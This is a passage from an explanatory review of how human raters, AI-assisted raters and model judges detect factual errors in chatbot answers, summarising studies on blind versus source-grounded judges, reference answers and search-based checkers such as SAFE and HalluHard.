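The percentages don't carry over to current chatbots, because the models date from 2023 and a product description or how-to guide differs from a biography full of dates and places. But the tendency is in the readers, and there is no obvious reason why newer models would have changed it.

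Length and references can also impress raters. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three academics grade answers from four chatbots over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written each answer. Two analysts then reviewed the scores and comments. The graders tended to treat long answers with many references as better, even when the references were irrelevant or didn't exist. They also mixed up the criteria, for example by marking an answer down for correctness when they objected to its depth. For one answer to a travel question, one academic gave the lowest score for relevance, another gave the middle score and the third gave the highest.

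In the last round, the researchers asked about things they had made up, including changes to a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini's answer acknowledged that there was no such charter but listed changes anyway. None of the three graders reported a problem, even though they worked on generative AI and knew the purpose of the exercise. The study is too small to show how common such lapses are.

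### One verdict for a whole text

Many summary benchmarks ask people to give the whole text a single label. These benchmarks define "faithful" by the strict rule, applied to sentences instead of claims. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether people apply that rule.

They had five open-weight models label each sentence of a summary 1 if the source document supported it and 0 if it didn't. They then took the minimum of those labels, which is the strict rule, and the mean, which gives partial credit. The Marrack biography has five sentences, and both its errors are in the first, so its minimum would be 0 and its mean 0.8. Finally, they measured how well each number correlated with the label people had given the whole summary.

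Suppose that people apply the strict rule and that the models make no mistakes. The minimum then equals the human label every time, so their correlation is 1. The mean must do worse, because failed summaries have different means depending on how many bad sentences they contain. If a summary has M sentences, each with an independent chance p of being faithful, the squared correlation between the mean and the human label is:

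M × p^(M−1) / (1 + p + … + p^(M−1))

With three sentences and p = 0.9, the correlation between the mean and the minimum is about 0.95. So if the mean fits the human labels at least as well as the minimum does, people weren't applying the strict rule.

This reasoning fails if the models are too inaccurate, because one false alarm lowers the minimum to 0 but changes the mean only a little. Inaccurate models could therefore produce the same result. Zhang and colleagues calculated how much model error would invalidate the test on each benchmark, then labelled the sentences of 100 summaries by hand to see how often the models were wrong. They also looked for summaries that people had passed but in which all five models flagged a sentence, and checked up to 25 of these per benchmark.

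| Benchmark | Models for which the mean fits better | Passed summaries with a sentence flagged by all five | Flagged sentences confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

The correlations are mixed on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm. Zhang and colleagues ran a simulation to show that a small difference can hide a large bias. On AggreFact-CNN, the mean would be ahead by only 0.03 even if 60% of the labels came from averaging. So the mixed results don't rule out bias, though they aren't evidence of it.

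The two clearer results also have weaknesses. More than half of the AggreFact-Other sentences the researchers labelled were fragments or unclear, leaving 28 for estimating the models' accuracy. For three of the five models, the margin of error extends past the test's limit. HaluEval has no such limit, and its differences are large. But half of its summaries are original reference summaries, labelled faithful, and the other half are hallucinated versions of them. The labels may reflect a summary's origin more than a careful reading of it.

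The hand-checked sentences are therefore better evidence than the correlations. The researchers confirmed 61 of 78 flagged sentences as errors, all in summaries labeled "faithful". The sample is small and the researchers did the checking themselves, but without seeing the models' verdicts or the original labels.

It is less clear that raters are averaging. A rater who applies the strict rule but notices each bad sentence only half the time would pass half of the summaries with one bad sentence, a quarter of those with two and an eighth of those with three. These verdicts also get steadily harsher as errors increase, much as an average would, so the correlations don't show whether raters forgive errors or overlook them. This matters because clearer instructions might stop raters from forgiving errors but wouldn't help them notice more of them.

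In all four benchmarks, raters checked a text against a source they were given. Someone grading a biography written by a chatbot usually has to find the source first, so the summary results may well understate how often raters miss wrong details in answers to open questions.

### What experts do differently

An expert already knows some of the facts and can recognise a doubtful one. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields, including biology, history and law, to compare pairs of long answers. Each pair had either two answers from Reddit users or one from a user and one from GPT-3, and the experts explained each choice in a paragraph.

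The researchers compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 that crowdworkers had written for an earlier project, WebGPT. Factual accuracy came up in 36 of the experts' explanations and 20 of the crowdworkers'. One expert, for example, objected that blood thinners can't break up clots, although an answer had implied they could. The crowdworkers generally checked whether the evidence documents they had been given supported a statement, which covered only part of the answer.

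Crowdworkers were much more likely than experts to choose an answer because it was concise or specific. That preference makes confident factual errors harder to catch, because a biography with an invented birth year looks more specific than one that leaves the year out.

The comparison is imperfect because the two groups saw different questions and the experts' explanations were about three times as long, which gave them more room to mention accuracy. Raters can also mention accuracy without finding errors. For both groups, the most common deciding factor was how easy the answer was to understand.

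Experts also disagree with one another. Their kappa ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to experts valuing different qualities in an answer. In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) found even lower agreement when experts chose between answers from GPT-4 and Reddit users. On a similar scale, agreement averaged 0.36, ranging from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law. The experts preferred GPT-4's answer 80.7% of the time, which the researchers attribute partly to its persuasive style.

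Sachdeva and colleagues got more useful information by asking the experts to highlight the exact words that were wrong and explain why. Across 698 questions, the experts marked about 1,800 passages, sorted into five types: false assumptions in the question, factual errors, irrelevant material, omissions, and unhelpful references or examples. One expert highlighted a Reddit user's statement that uranium is a fairly rare element, and cited the World Nuclear Association as evidence against it. Anyone can check a mark like that, unlike a bare preference. By these marks, both kinds of answer did well on factual accuracy and worse on completeness and references.

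However, highlighting doesn't show what the experts missed. Nobody had a list of the errors in these answers, and the agreement figures cover only the experts' preferences. Experts are also slow. Those in the 2023 study took 15 to 30 minutes per question, which is 16 to 32 questions per person in an eight-hour day.

### Smaller units, more time and search tools

Asking raters to label each claim makes them look at every claim and removes the temptation to average. The rater decides only whether Marrack was born in 1894, and the scoring rule determines whether an error there fails the biography. Hosking and colleagues found a related effect: raters' overall scores followed specific faults more closely when they had looked for those faults first than when they had only given a general impression.

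Sentences may still be too large a unit. Zhang and colleagues repeated their test on two collections of summaries in which people had labelled each sentence. A model split each sentence into about five claims, and the same five models checked the claims. In all ten comparisons, the mean of the claims' scores fitted the human labels better than the minimum did.

All five models flagged at least one claim in 13.9% of the sentences that people had passed in one collection, and in 9.8% in the other. The researchers reviewed ten of these sentences from each collection and confirmed nine of the 20 as errors. In one, the summary referred to Resolution 20-0386 when the source had 21-0386. In another, it said that sales-tax collection had increased by 40%, while the source said that collection stood at 40%, compared with 32% a year earlier. A rater can miss wrong details like these while agreeing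 with the rest of the sentence. The other 11 sentences weren't confirmed as errors, so mistakes by the models probably explain some of the disagreement with people.

The evidence for grading in smaller units is still indirect. None of these studies used a list of known errors to compare raters who graded whole answers with raters who graded the same answers claim by claim. Such a comparison would show how much raters miss because of the format and how much because the claims are hard to check.

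A search engine helps raters less than one might expect. Hosking and colleagues had already told their raters to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, but few can have done so thoroughly. Raters earned £0.60 for each pair of texts, and the median rater made over £13 an hour, so the median rater spent less than three minutes checking both texts for every type of fault.

Raters also miss things even when they have the evidence. In *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) studied trained raters who compared sentences from long answers with the passages they cited and judged whether each sentence had full, partial or no support. (TREC is a long-running series of evaluations of search systems, and NIST supplied the raters.) Some raters overlooked a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others marked sentences as supported when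 the passage didn't support them, and the researchers suspect that these raters relied on what they already knew about the topic.

The researchers re-examined disputed cases and found that the original raters had often been too strict. Hosking's crowdworkers, by contrast, had been too lenient. The difference may come from what the raters were looking for. A rater who skims a passage for support and doesn't find it will answer "no support", while one who skims an answer for errors and doesn't find any will pass it. If that is right, a project that wants to catch wrong details should ask raters to find evidence for each claim before passing it. Careless reading would then produce false alarms, which a second rater can clear far more easily than they can find an error nobody flagged.

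### Help from a model, and over-reliance

A model can search and read much faster than a rater can, but a rater who over-relies on it may make mistakes that they wouldn't have made alone.

In an early study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 crowdworkers check claims. Some used a search engine, while others read a model's explanation of whether the claim was true. Those who read explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they trusted explanations that were wrong too much.

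*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) examined which parts of a model's help cause problems. Raters judged 1,918 individual sentences from Gemini's answers, and the researchers compared their verdicts with labels from higher-quality raters. The researchers also built an assistant that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict with a confidence figure. The assistant alone was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote of raters.

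Human raters were more useful where the assistant was unsure. On the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of the raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the assistant's for the rest was 89.3% accurate, better than using either alone.

New groups of raters then judged the difficult sentences, with each group seeing different parts of the assistant's output. Search results with selected quotations and no verdict helped most. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, raters with the evidence were 64.0% accurate, about the same as the 61.5% for raters without help.

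Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the assistant was right. But when it was wrong, these raters did significantly worse than raters with no help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Neither search results without the selected quotations nor a pair of arguments for opposite verdicts made a measurable difference. Raters seem to benefit from having the right passage found for them.

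Showing raters only the evidence is safer than also showing them the assistant's argument. Suppose the assistant finds a museum page that gives Marrack's birth year as 1889, misreads it, and concludes that 1894 is correct. A rater can notice the mismatch from the quotation alone, but has less reason to read it carefully when it comes with a well-argued paragraph ending in "accurate".

Combining the assistant with a majority vote of evidence-assisted raters brought accuracy to 91.3%, two points more than with unassisted raters. Practice may explain some of that gain, because the unassisted raters came from the first wave and the assisted ones from a later wave that was open to people who had already taken part. In the final wave, unassisted raters and the assistant together reached 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing raters the full output with verdicts and confidence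 made them less accurate than giving them no help.

Jain and colleagues attribute the raters' improvement to experience. Individual accuracy without help rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the last. But raters also slowed down, from about 25 sentences an hour to an average of 13 across the final experiments, some of which included help. The extra time may have mattered as much as practice. A project could test this by giving equally experienced raters different amounts of time.

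These figures are all plain accuracy, so they can't show directly how much the evidence improved sensitivity.

Showing raters a verdict also makes agreement harder to interpret. Thakur and colleagues compared two labeling methods in the TREC exercise. On 22 topics, raters judged from scratch and agreed with GPT-4o 56% of the time. On 14 other topics, they saw GPT-4o's label first and could change it, and agreement rose to 72%. The difference in topics may account for some of the rise. The rest could come from raters catching their own careless mistakes after seeing GPT-4o's label, from raters deferring to GPT-4o, or from both.

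Another person re-judged 537 cases where the rater and GPT-4o disagreed. This judge agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original rater, by 51% to 31% where raters had worked from scratch and by 52% to 37% where they had edited. So accepting GPT-4o's label would often have been an improvement. But the review left out cases where a rater accepted a wrong label from GPT-4o, because the two then agreed. The study therefore can't show how much raters over-relied on GPT-4o.

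Two experiments from 2026 used newer models and had people answer questions instead of grading answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. It rose 17.4 points where the model had been right and 5.3 points where it had been wrong, though the smaller gain could not be distinguished from chance. People had adopted good suggestions but hadn't become much better at rejecting bad ones.

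People may also have few mistakes left to correct on simple facts. On SimpleQA Verified, the model got 98.3% right and the human majority got 81.7%. This suggests that general raters working from scratch add little on questions of this kind, though it doesn't settle how well people can check the dozens of claims in a long answer.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks that ranged from factual questions to spotting deception by an AI system. They combined three raters' answers to each item. On items that Anthropic's model Sonnet got wrong, unassisted raters got 36.7% right, while raters who saw up to three suggested answers from Sonnet got 20.6% right. In another method, Gemini divided the task into parts and answered those it was confident about, leaving the rest to the rater. On items that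 Gemini got wrong, raters' accuracy fell from 36.2% without this help to 21.8% with it.

To keep raters from relying too much on Sonnet's suggestions, the researchers shuffled them and hid the model's confidence, but this didn't help much. In one set of tasks, when Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong but another was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a suggestion chose the right one. On FACTS, a set of factual questions, overall accuracy was 26.3 points lower with the suggestions than without them. The assistants had no access to search and might do better with it.

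Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. The results still show why overall accuracy is a poor test of a rating assistant. With the Gemini method, overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, even though raters corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes.

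## Why do model judges miss errors when they see only the answer?

A judge that sees only the answer can check a claim only against what it learned in training. Suppose a biography says Odile Marrack was born in 1894, when the correct year is 1889. A judge that never learned the correct year can't catch the error, because nothing else in the biography reveals it. The model that wrote the biography probably hadn't learned the year either, since both models learned from similar text and few documents mention her. Such judges are therefore likely to be weakest on the obscure dates, places and people that answering models also get wrong.

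A judge that doesn't recognise a claim still has to pass it or flag it. It will miss errors if it passes everything it can't contradict, and raise false alarms if it flags everything it can't confirm. Suppose it flags a share f of unfamiliar claims, whether or not they are true. On average, it catches a share f of the errors and passes a share 1 − f of the correct claims, so its balanced accuracy on these claims is (f + 1 − f) / 2, or 50%, for any f. Telling the judge to be stricter raises f but doesn't improve this accuracy.

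### The same judge with and without the source

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), researchers at the evaluation company Hosho, measured how much worse a judge performs without the source document. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, they gave the same model the same prompt with and without the document.

In one example, the question was the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't give enough information. A judge that saw only the answer checked it three times and found nothing wrong. When the judge was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

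The main comparison used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges. They graded 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They also looked for errors in 300 answers written from retrieved passages. Fifty of those answers had no errors. The table gives the range across the three judges.

| Measure | Without the source | With the source |
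|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy on labelled claims | 56.5–58.7% | 77.5–79.5% |
| F1 for finding the wrong text in answers | 0.185–0.217 | 0.336–0.476 |
| Share of text flagged in error-free answers | 73–80% | 25–57% |

A more expensive judge didn't make up for the missing source. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini, but its blind balanced accuracy was only about one point higher. Gemini with the source easily beat Opus without it.

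With these figures, the formula given earlier multiplies the true difference between two answering models' error rates by 0.13 to 0.17 for the blind judges. Two models whose error rates differ by 10 points would therefore appear less than 2 points apart. If the judges had the source, the models would appear 5.5 to 5.9 points apart.

Some blind judges flag too much rather than too little. On news summaries, Gemini without the article flagged 93% of the sentences that contained errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the sentences that contained errors and 31% of the correct ones. A developer who looked only at sensitivity would have preferred the blind judge, even though its flags were very weak evidence of an error.

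It is less clear how many more errors a judge finds when it also sees the source. In one analysis of retrieval-based answers, seeing the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91%. Under a different method of matching the judge's complaints to the marked errors, the share fell slightly, from 95% to 92%. That method credits a judge for quoting a passage that contains an error even if the complaint is about something else, so it inflates the score of a judge that sees only the answer and quotes most of it. Kumar and colleagues base their argument on the results that don't need such matching.

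Checking whether an answer contradicts itself doesn't solve the problem. Adding such a check to the blind judge reduced false alarms from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer, but it also reduced the share of errors found from 65% to 30%. Most of these answers contradicted the source without contradicting themselves.

Across 49 types of error, showing the judge the source raised the share of errors found by an average of 21 percentage points when the evidence for the error was entirely outside the answer, but lowered it by 10 points when the evidence was entirely in the answer. The judge also did worse with the source text on two sets of translations out of English. For long documents, adding the source raised balanced accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0%.

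Most of the errors in these tests contradicted a supplied document. A judge that sees only the answer can't check it against retrieved passages, but its training data may well include facts about a famous person. The gap of about 20 points is therefore good evidence that judges need the source when they grade answers about documents, but it isn't an estimate of the gap for biographies written from memory.

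The researchers also recorded 83 predictions before running the relevant tests, many derived from W. Ross Ashby's theory of how machines regulate themselves. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met their thresholds and 50 went in the expected direction. Eighteen met failure conditions the researchers had set in advance. For example, they expected the source to help more on questions with a wider variety of possible answers, but found no such relationship. Predictions about the gap between judges with and without the source did much better, so the measurements deserve more confidence than the theory. The researchers kept the predictions in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers can't confirm when the predictions were written.

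A blind judge may form its own answer to the question and mark down anything different. Researchers suspect this because a judge's balanced accuracy rose by 14.5 points when they removed the question, although they had expected it to fall. The judge flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and only 20% when it didn't. However, the two prompts also differed in wording, which could have affected the results.

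### Can a judge grade a question it can't answer?

If a blind judge grades against its own answer, it should do badly on questions it gets wrong. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing test. Six models answered all 200. Experts then marked each of the 1,200 answers right or wrong, failing an answer if any part of it was wrong. The resulting dataset, VERDICTS, excludes the 14% of answers on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

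Five of the six models also served as judges. The experts had marked those models' own answers, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it hadn't. The table shows each judge's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | No reference, judge had been right | No reference, judge had been wrong | Expert reference, judge had been right | Expert reference, judge had been wrong |
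|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed less with the experts on questions it had itself got wrong. Giving the judges an expert's answer raised agreement sharply, so the problem was mainly that they lacked the right answer, rather than that those questions were harder to grade. The same pattern appeared when judges chose between two answers, exactly one of which was correct. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.78 on questions it had got right and 0.30 on questions it had got wrong. Giving GPT-4o its own answer as a reference lowered the 0.30 to 0.16.

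A small judge such as Qwen 2.5 7B can therefore be more reliable with the expert's answer than a much larger judge without it. The judges in this study are old, and many of the questions required calculations. A current model would answer more of the questions correctly, so it should also grade more of the answers correctly. But the problem would remain wherever the judge doesn't know the answer, as is often true of an obscure engineer's birth year.

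In CREATE, a benchmark by Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026), models must connect people, genes or drugs through a chain of facts, such as that two actors appeared in the same film. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, classifies each link as real or not without searching. One of the researchers checked 346 links on the web and found that 72 were false.

The judge caught 94% of the false links but also rejected 23% of the true ones, so only 52% of the links it rejected were false. The researchers name two main causes of its mistakes, which are obscure people and facts, and misread relationships. For example, the judge rejected a link between the musicians Rick McPhail and Thees Uhlmann because there was "no verifiable record of a musician named Rick McPhail". McPhail is a real musician, but the judge treated its own lack of information as evidence that someone had made him up.

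More than a fifth of the links in this sample were false. If a judge with the same rates checked answers in which 5% of claims were false, fewer than one in five of the claims it flagged would actually be false.

The judge's balanced accuracy was still 86%, far above the roughly 57% that Kumar and colleagues found without a source. CREATE concerns facts about the world, many of which a model could have learned, so some blind judges are clearly much better than chance on such facts. But a judge that readily rejects anything unfamiliar will also catch invented people and relationships easily. The test doesn't show how well the judge would catch a slightly wrong date for a real person.

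### How much evidence does a judge need?

A judge can find almost as many errors with a few relevant source sentences as with the whole source. For 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. It found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, which missed the researchers' target. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint cut false alarms to 2.88, and the judge still caught almost as many errors.

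The relevance of the source material mattered much more than its length. Placing the right source among ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors found by five percentage points. The judge raised 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer with the right source, 12.4 with no source, and 20.9 with the source for a different question. It also caught more real errors with the wrong source than with none, but only because it flagged more of everything. These experiments started with a known source, whereas a judge that uses search has to find one.

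Whether a judge can grade well with a correct answer instead of a source depends on how many different answers would be acceptable. The table shows Gemini's balanced accuracy on two tasks.

| What the judge received | News summaries | Questions with one right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 56.5% | 64.5% |
| Reference answer only | 55.2% | 91.9% |
| Source only | 76.9% | 85.2% |
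| Both | 61.8% | 90.3% |

When the judge saw a reference summary along with the article, it wrongly flagged 70% of correct sentences, up from 31% with the article alone. A good summary leaves out many true facts, and the judge tended to call a sentence unsupported if it contained one of them, even when the article confirmed it. On questions with one right answer, by contrast, the reference contained everything the judge needed.

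These results come from one judge and one dataset for each task, but biographies probably resemble summaries more than short questions. If a reference biography of Marrack doesn't mention her handbook, a judge could flag a true claim about it. A list of dates and places from a reliable record would be a safer standard for checking details than a finished biography.

The reference also has to be right. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 GPT-4 answers that MT-Bench supplied as references and found that 15 were wrong or had faulty reasoning. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, deliberately wrong references lowered the judges' agreement with experts from a kappa of 0.46 to 0.21. GPT-4o answers that experts had confirmed worked almost as well as human-written references, with a kappa of 0.61 against 0.69. Experts may therefore be able to check references instead of writing them,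 which should take less time.

### Do judges follow a reference they think is wrong?

A correct reference won't help if the judge ignores it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference*. They replaced correct references with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade answers only against the reference. In one example, the question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and they replaced "Shere Khan" with "Bing Russell", so an answer that named Bing Russell should have passed.

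The table shows how often several judges gave the verdict the reference required on SciQ, a set of science questions. The wrong references here were random answers of the same general type.

| Judge | Original reference | Wrong reference | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 48.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 41.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 49.3 |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.0% | 85.2% | 13.8 |
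| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 2.3 |

With the wrong reference, GPT-4o usually rejected the original answer, as instructed, but it accepted the answer that matched the reference only 14% of the time. It apparently rejected the original for not matching the reference and the other answer for being untrue, so its 49.8% score wasn't the result of random guessing. When the replacement reference matched a judge's own mistaken belief, the loss almost disappeared.

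Lee and colleagues call this a "fundamental limitation" of model judges, partly because larger models in the same family were often no better. But GPT-5 lost less than three points on all four sets of questions, whether the replacement was random or plausible. This is strong evidence that the limitation isn't inherent in model judges.

The researchers also tried to fix this with different prompts, but only on GPT-4o. A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced its loss on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points, while asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points. Versions of Qwen trained to reason before answering usually lost less than the ordinary versions, though the smaller one still lost 40 points on SciQ. Training a model to reason seems to matter more than prompting it to, but these comparisons don't show which part of the training helps.

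Judges followed the reference less often when the wrong answer named a very well-known person, and when the fact never changes. They presumably have weaker beliefs about an engineer few people have written about, so a reference should be most effective for obscure facts, where judges that see only the answer most need one.

A judge is sometimes right to question a reference. Krumdick and colleagues saw cases in which a judge noticed that the reference was wrong and graded the answer correctly. A grading system could ask the judge to follow the reference but report any suspected mistake separately. A person could then check the reference without the judge silently changing the standard.

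### Length, order and a judge's own answers

A judge may also prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In VERDICTS, judges on average passed more wrong answers when grading their own answers than when grading other models' answers. The difference was especially large when judges had no reference answer or used their own as the reference, and an expert's reference reduced it.

Favouritism could produce this result, but so could shared gaps in knowledge. A model that gives Marrack's birth year as 1894 when it writes the biography will probably accept that year when it acts as the judge. The comparison was between a judge's own answers and those of all other models, so it doesn't show whether judges favour other models from the same developer. A judge from another developer would help with factual errors only if it had learned different facts.

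The evidence on length is less direct. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) compared three model judges with people in choosing between two long answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout each agreed with people about 68% or 69% of the time. When they disagreed, GPT-4o chose the longer answer in 248 of 419 cases (59%), Gemini in 57% and Llama in 54%.

Reversing the order of the answers changed each judge's overall accuracy by two points or less. That may understate the effect of order, because choices that switch from right to wrong can cancel out those that switch from wrong to right. Small misspellings had a larger effect, lowering GPT-4o's accuracy by about 11% in relative terms, although the researchers had selected misspellings that could fool another model.

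None of these figures measures how many factual errors the judges missed, because people didn't necessarily prefer the more accurate answer. Jahan and colleagues also built a simple statistical model to predict the human choices from nine qualities. Coherence had a weight of 0.59 and completeness 0.41, while factuality had only 0.05. A small model produced the factuality scores, and its errors may have lowered that weight. Even so, a judge could match human preferences fairly well while giving almost no weight to wrong dates.

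Style could make model judges miss more errors. Lee and colleagues cite earlier findings that judges favour well-formatted answers and answers that express no doubt. Judges with this preference would favour confident wording, which also makes human raters report fewer errors.

### When a model revises its answer on a blind judge's advice

Some systems send a judge's criticisms back to the answering model and ask it to revise. Kumar and colleagues tested whether this helps by comparing several kinds of feedback with a plain instruction to revise. They scored the revisions with automatic checks instead of another model judge. The table shows the share of requirements met or answers correct after one round of revision, with Gemini as the judge.

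| Feedback | Following instructions | Answering questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the missing material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only "revise" | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Report from a perfect checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The damage was clearest on following instructions. After the blind judge's feedback, the models fixed 90 requirements they had missed but broke 331 they had already met. When told only to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331, and the models broke the rest while changing something else. On a smaller set of responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73% after one round of blind feedback and to 68% after three.

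That test was unusually hard for the judge, which was given only the response, not the task. In a follow-up, the judge was also given the user's request, but without the detailed requirements, much as if those were in hidden system instructions. The share of requirements met still fell by eight points. In another version of the test, acting on only the most serious complaint reduced the harm but didn't remove it.

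The question-answering test is closer to checking facts. The blind judge saw the question and the answer but not the source, and revising with its feedback lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. A plain instruction to revise lowered it by 3.0 points, and the difference is too small to attribute to the judge's feedback. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini as the judge, blind feedback lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, while feedback based on the source raised it by 15.7. The small Llama-3.1-8B did the revising, and a stronger model might be better at ignoring bad advice.

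Wrong complaints can make a biography less accurate. If a blind judge flags 1927, the correct year of Marrack's patent, as doubtful, the answering model may replace it with a guess. The biography would then have three wrong details instead of two.

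## How well do judges that look things up perform?

A search judge can check facts it never learned. For example, if a museum's website gives Odile Marrack's birth year as 1889, a judge that finds the page can reject "1894". But it may not find the page, or may see only a few lines of it.

### SAFE and the crowdworkers

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) appeared in 2024, and many researchers still use it. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes SAFE as first splitting an answer into claims that make sense on their own. To check a claim such as "Odile Marrack was born in 1894", a model writes a search query, such as "Odile Marrack engineer born". A search service returns snippets, the short extracts that Google shows under each result. The model writes its next query based on what it has found, perhaps adding "Plymouth" or "Tarrant Dock Company". After five searches,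 it reasons over the snippets to decide whether they support the claim. If one of them reads "Odile Marrack (1889–1968), hydraulic engineer", the claim should fail.

*Long-form factuality in large language models* compared SAFE's verdicts with crowdworkers' labels on about 16,000 claims and found that they agreed on 72%. The researchers reviewed 100 randomly chosen disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. SAFE cost less than a twentieth as much as the crowdworkers.

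If SAFE was right in 76% of all the disagreements, then it was right and the crowd wrong on about 21% of the claims, and the reverse was true on at most 7%. SAFE's accuracy would therefore be at least 14 points higher than the crowd's. With a sample of 100, the margin of error on the 76% is about eight points, far too small to reverse the result. The review covered only disagreements, so it doesn't show how accurate SAFE was overall. SAFE and the crowd may have accepted some of the same wrong birth years.

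The review also doesn't show that SAFE has better judgement than the raters. The crowd labels came from FActScore, whose raters checked claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE searched the whole web. Suppose Wikipedia doesn't mention Marrack's handbook but a library catalogue does. A rater who marks the claim "not supported" has followed the instructions, yet this would count as a win for SAFE in the review. Wider access is still an advantage for a developer who just wants correct labels. To find out whether the model also weighs evidence better, researchers would have to give it and the raters the same pages. Jain and colleagues found that raters did better when given well-chosen quotations, so access probably explains at least part of the gap.

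### Details the snippets leave out

SAFE reads search snippets but never opens the pages they come from. A snippet may confirm a famous person's birthday, but it is unlikely to include a figure from a table, a footnote or the middle of a long PDF. Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE may therefore reject a true claim because the supporting passage never came up, or accept a false one because a fragment seems to confirm it. For example, the snippet "Marrack … Plymouth … 1894" might seem to support a claim about Marrack herself when the page is about the year her father opened a boatyard there.

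In one case, an answer cited a 2016 review article on leptoquarks, which are hypothetical particles, for a claim about how they could affect a rare type of particle decay. SAFE had only general descriptions of the article and rejected the claim. A judge that fetched the article found that it discussed exactly this effect. Missing context like this explained about half of the cases in which SAFE was wrong about a source's content and the other judge was right. In the rest, the judges differed in how closely a claim had to match the source's wording.

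### Reading the cited document

That other judge is part of HalluHard, a test that Fan and colleagues published in February 2026. They wanted harder questions because, by their account, the GPT-5 models had an error rate of only about 1% on LongFact, the question set that was released with SAFE.

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Half of the research-paper questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. A model playing the user asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. The answering model must put a citation next to every factual statement.

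Outside coding, the judge checks only claims that come with a citation. It searches for up to five rounds and stops early if it has enough evidence. In each round it typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF. It then splits the text into blocks and keeps the most relevant ones, up to about 1,500 words in total. If that isn't enough to judge the claim, a model with its own web search takes over. The judge can therefore use a passage from anywhere in a document, but it can miss a detail if the selection step drops the right block.

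The judge gives separate verdicts on whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. In one example, a model wrote that the SimpleQA test covered "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced the test. The judge passed the reference because the paper exists, but failed the content because the paper says that the answers should not change over time.

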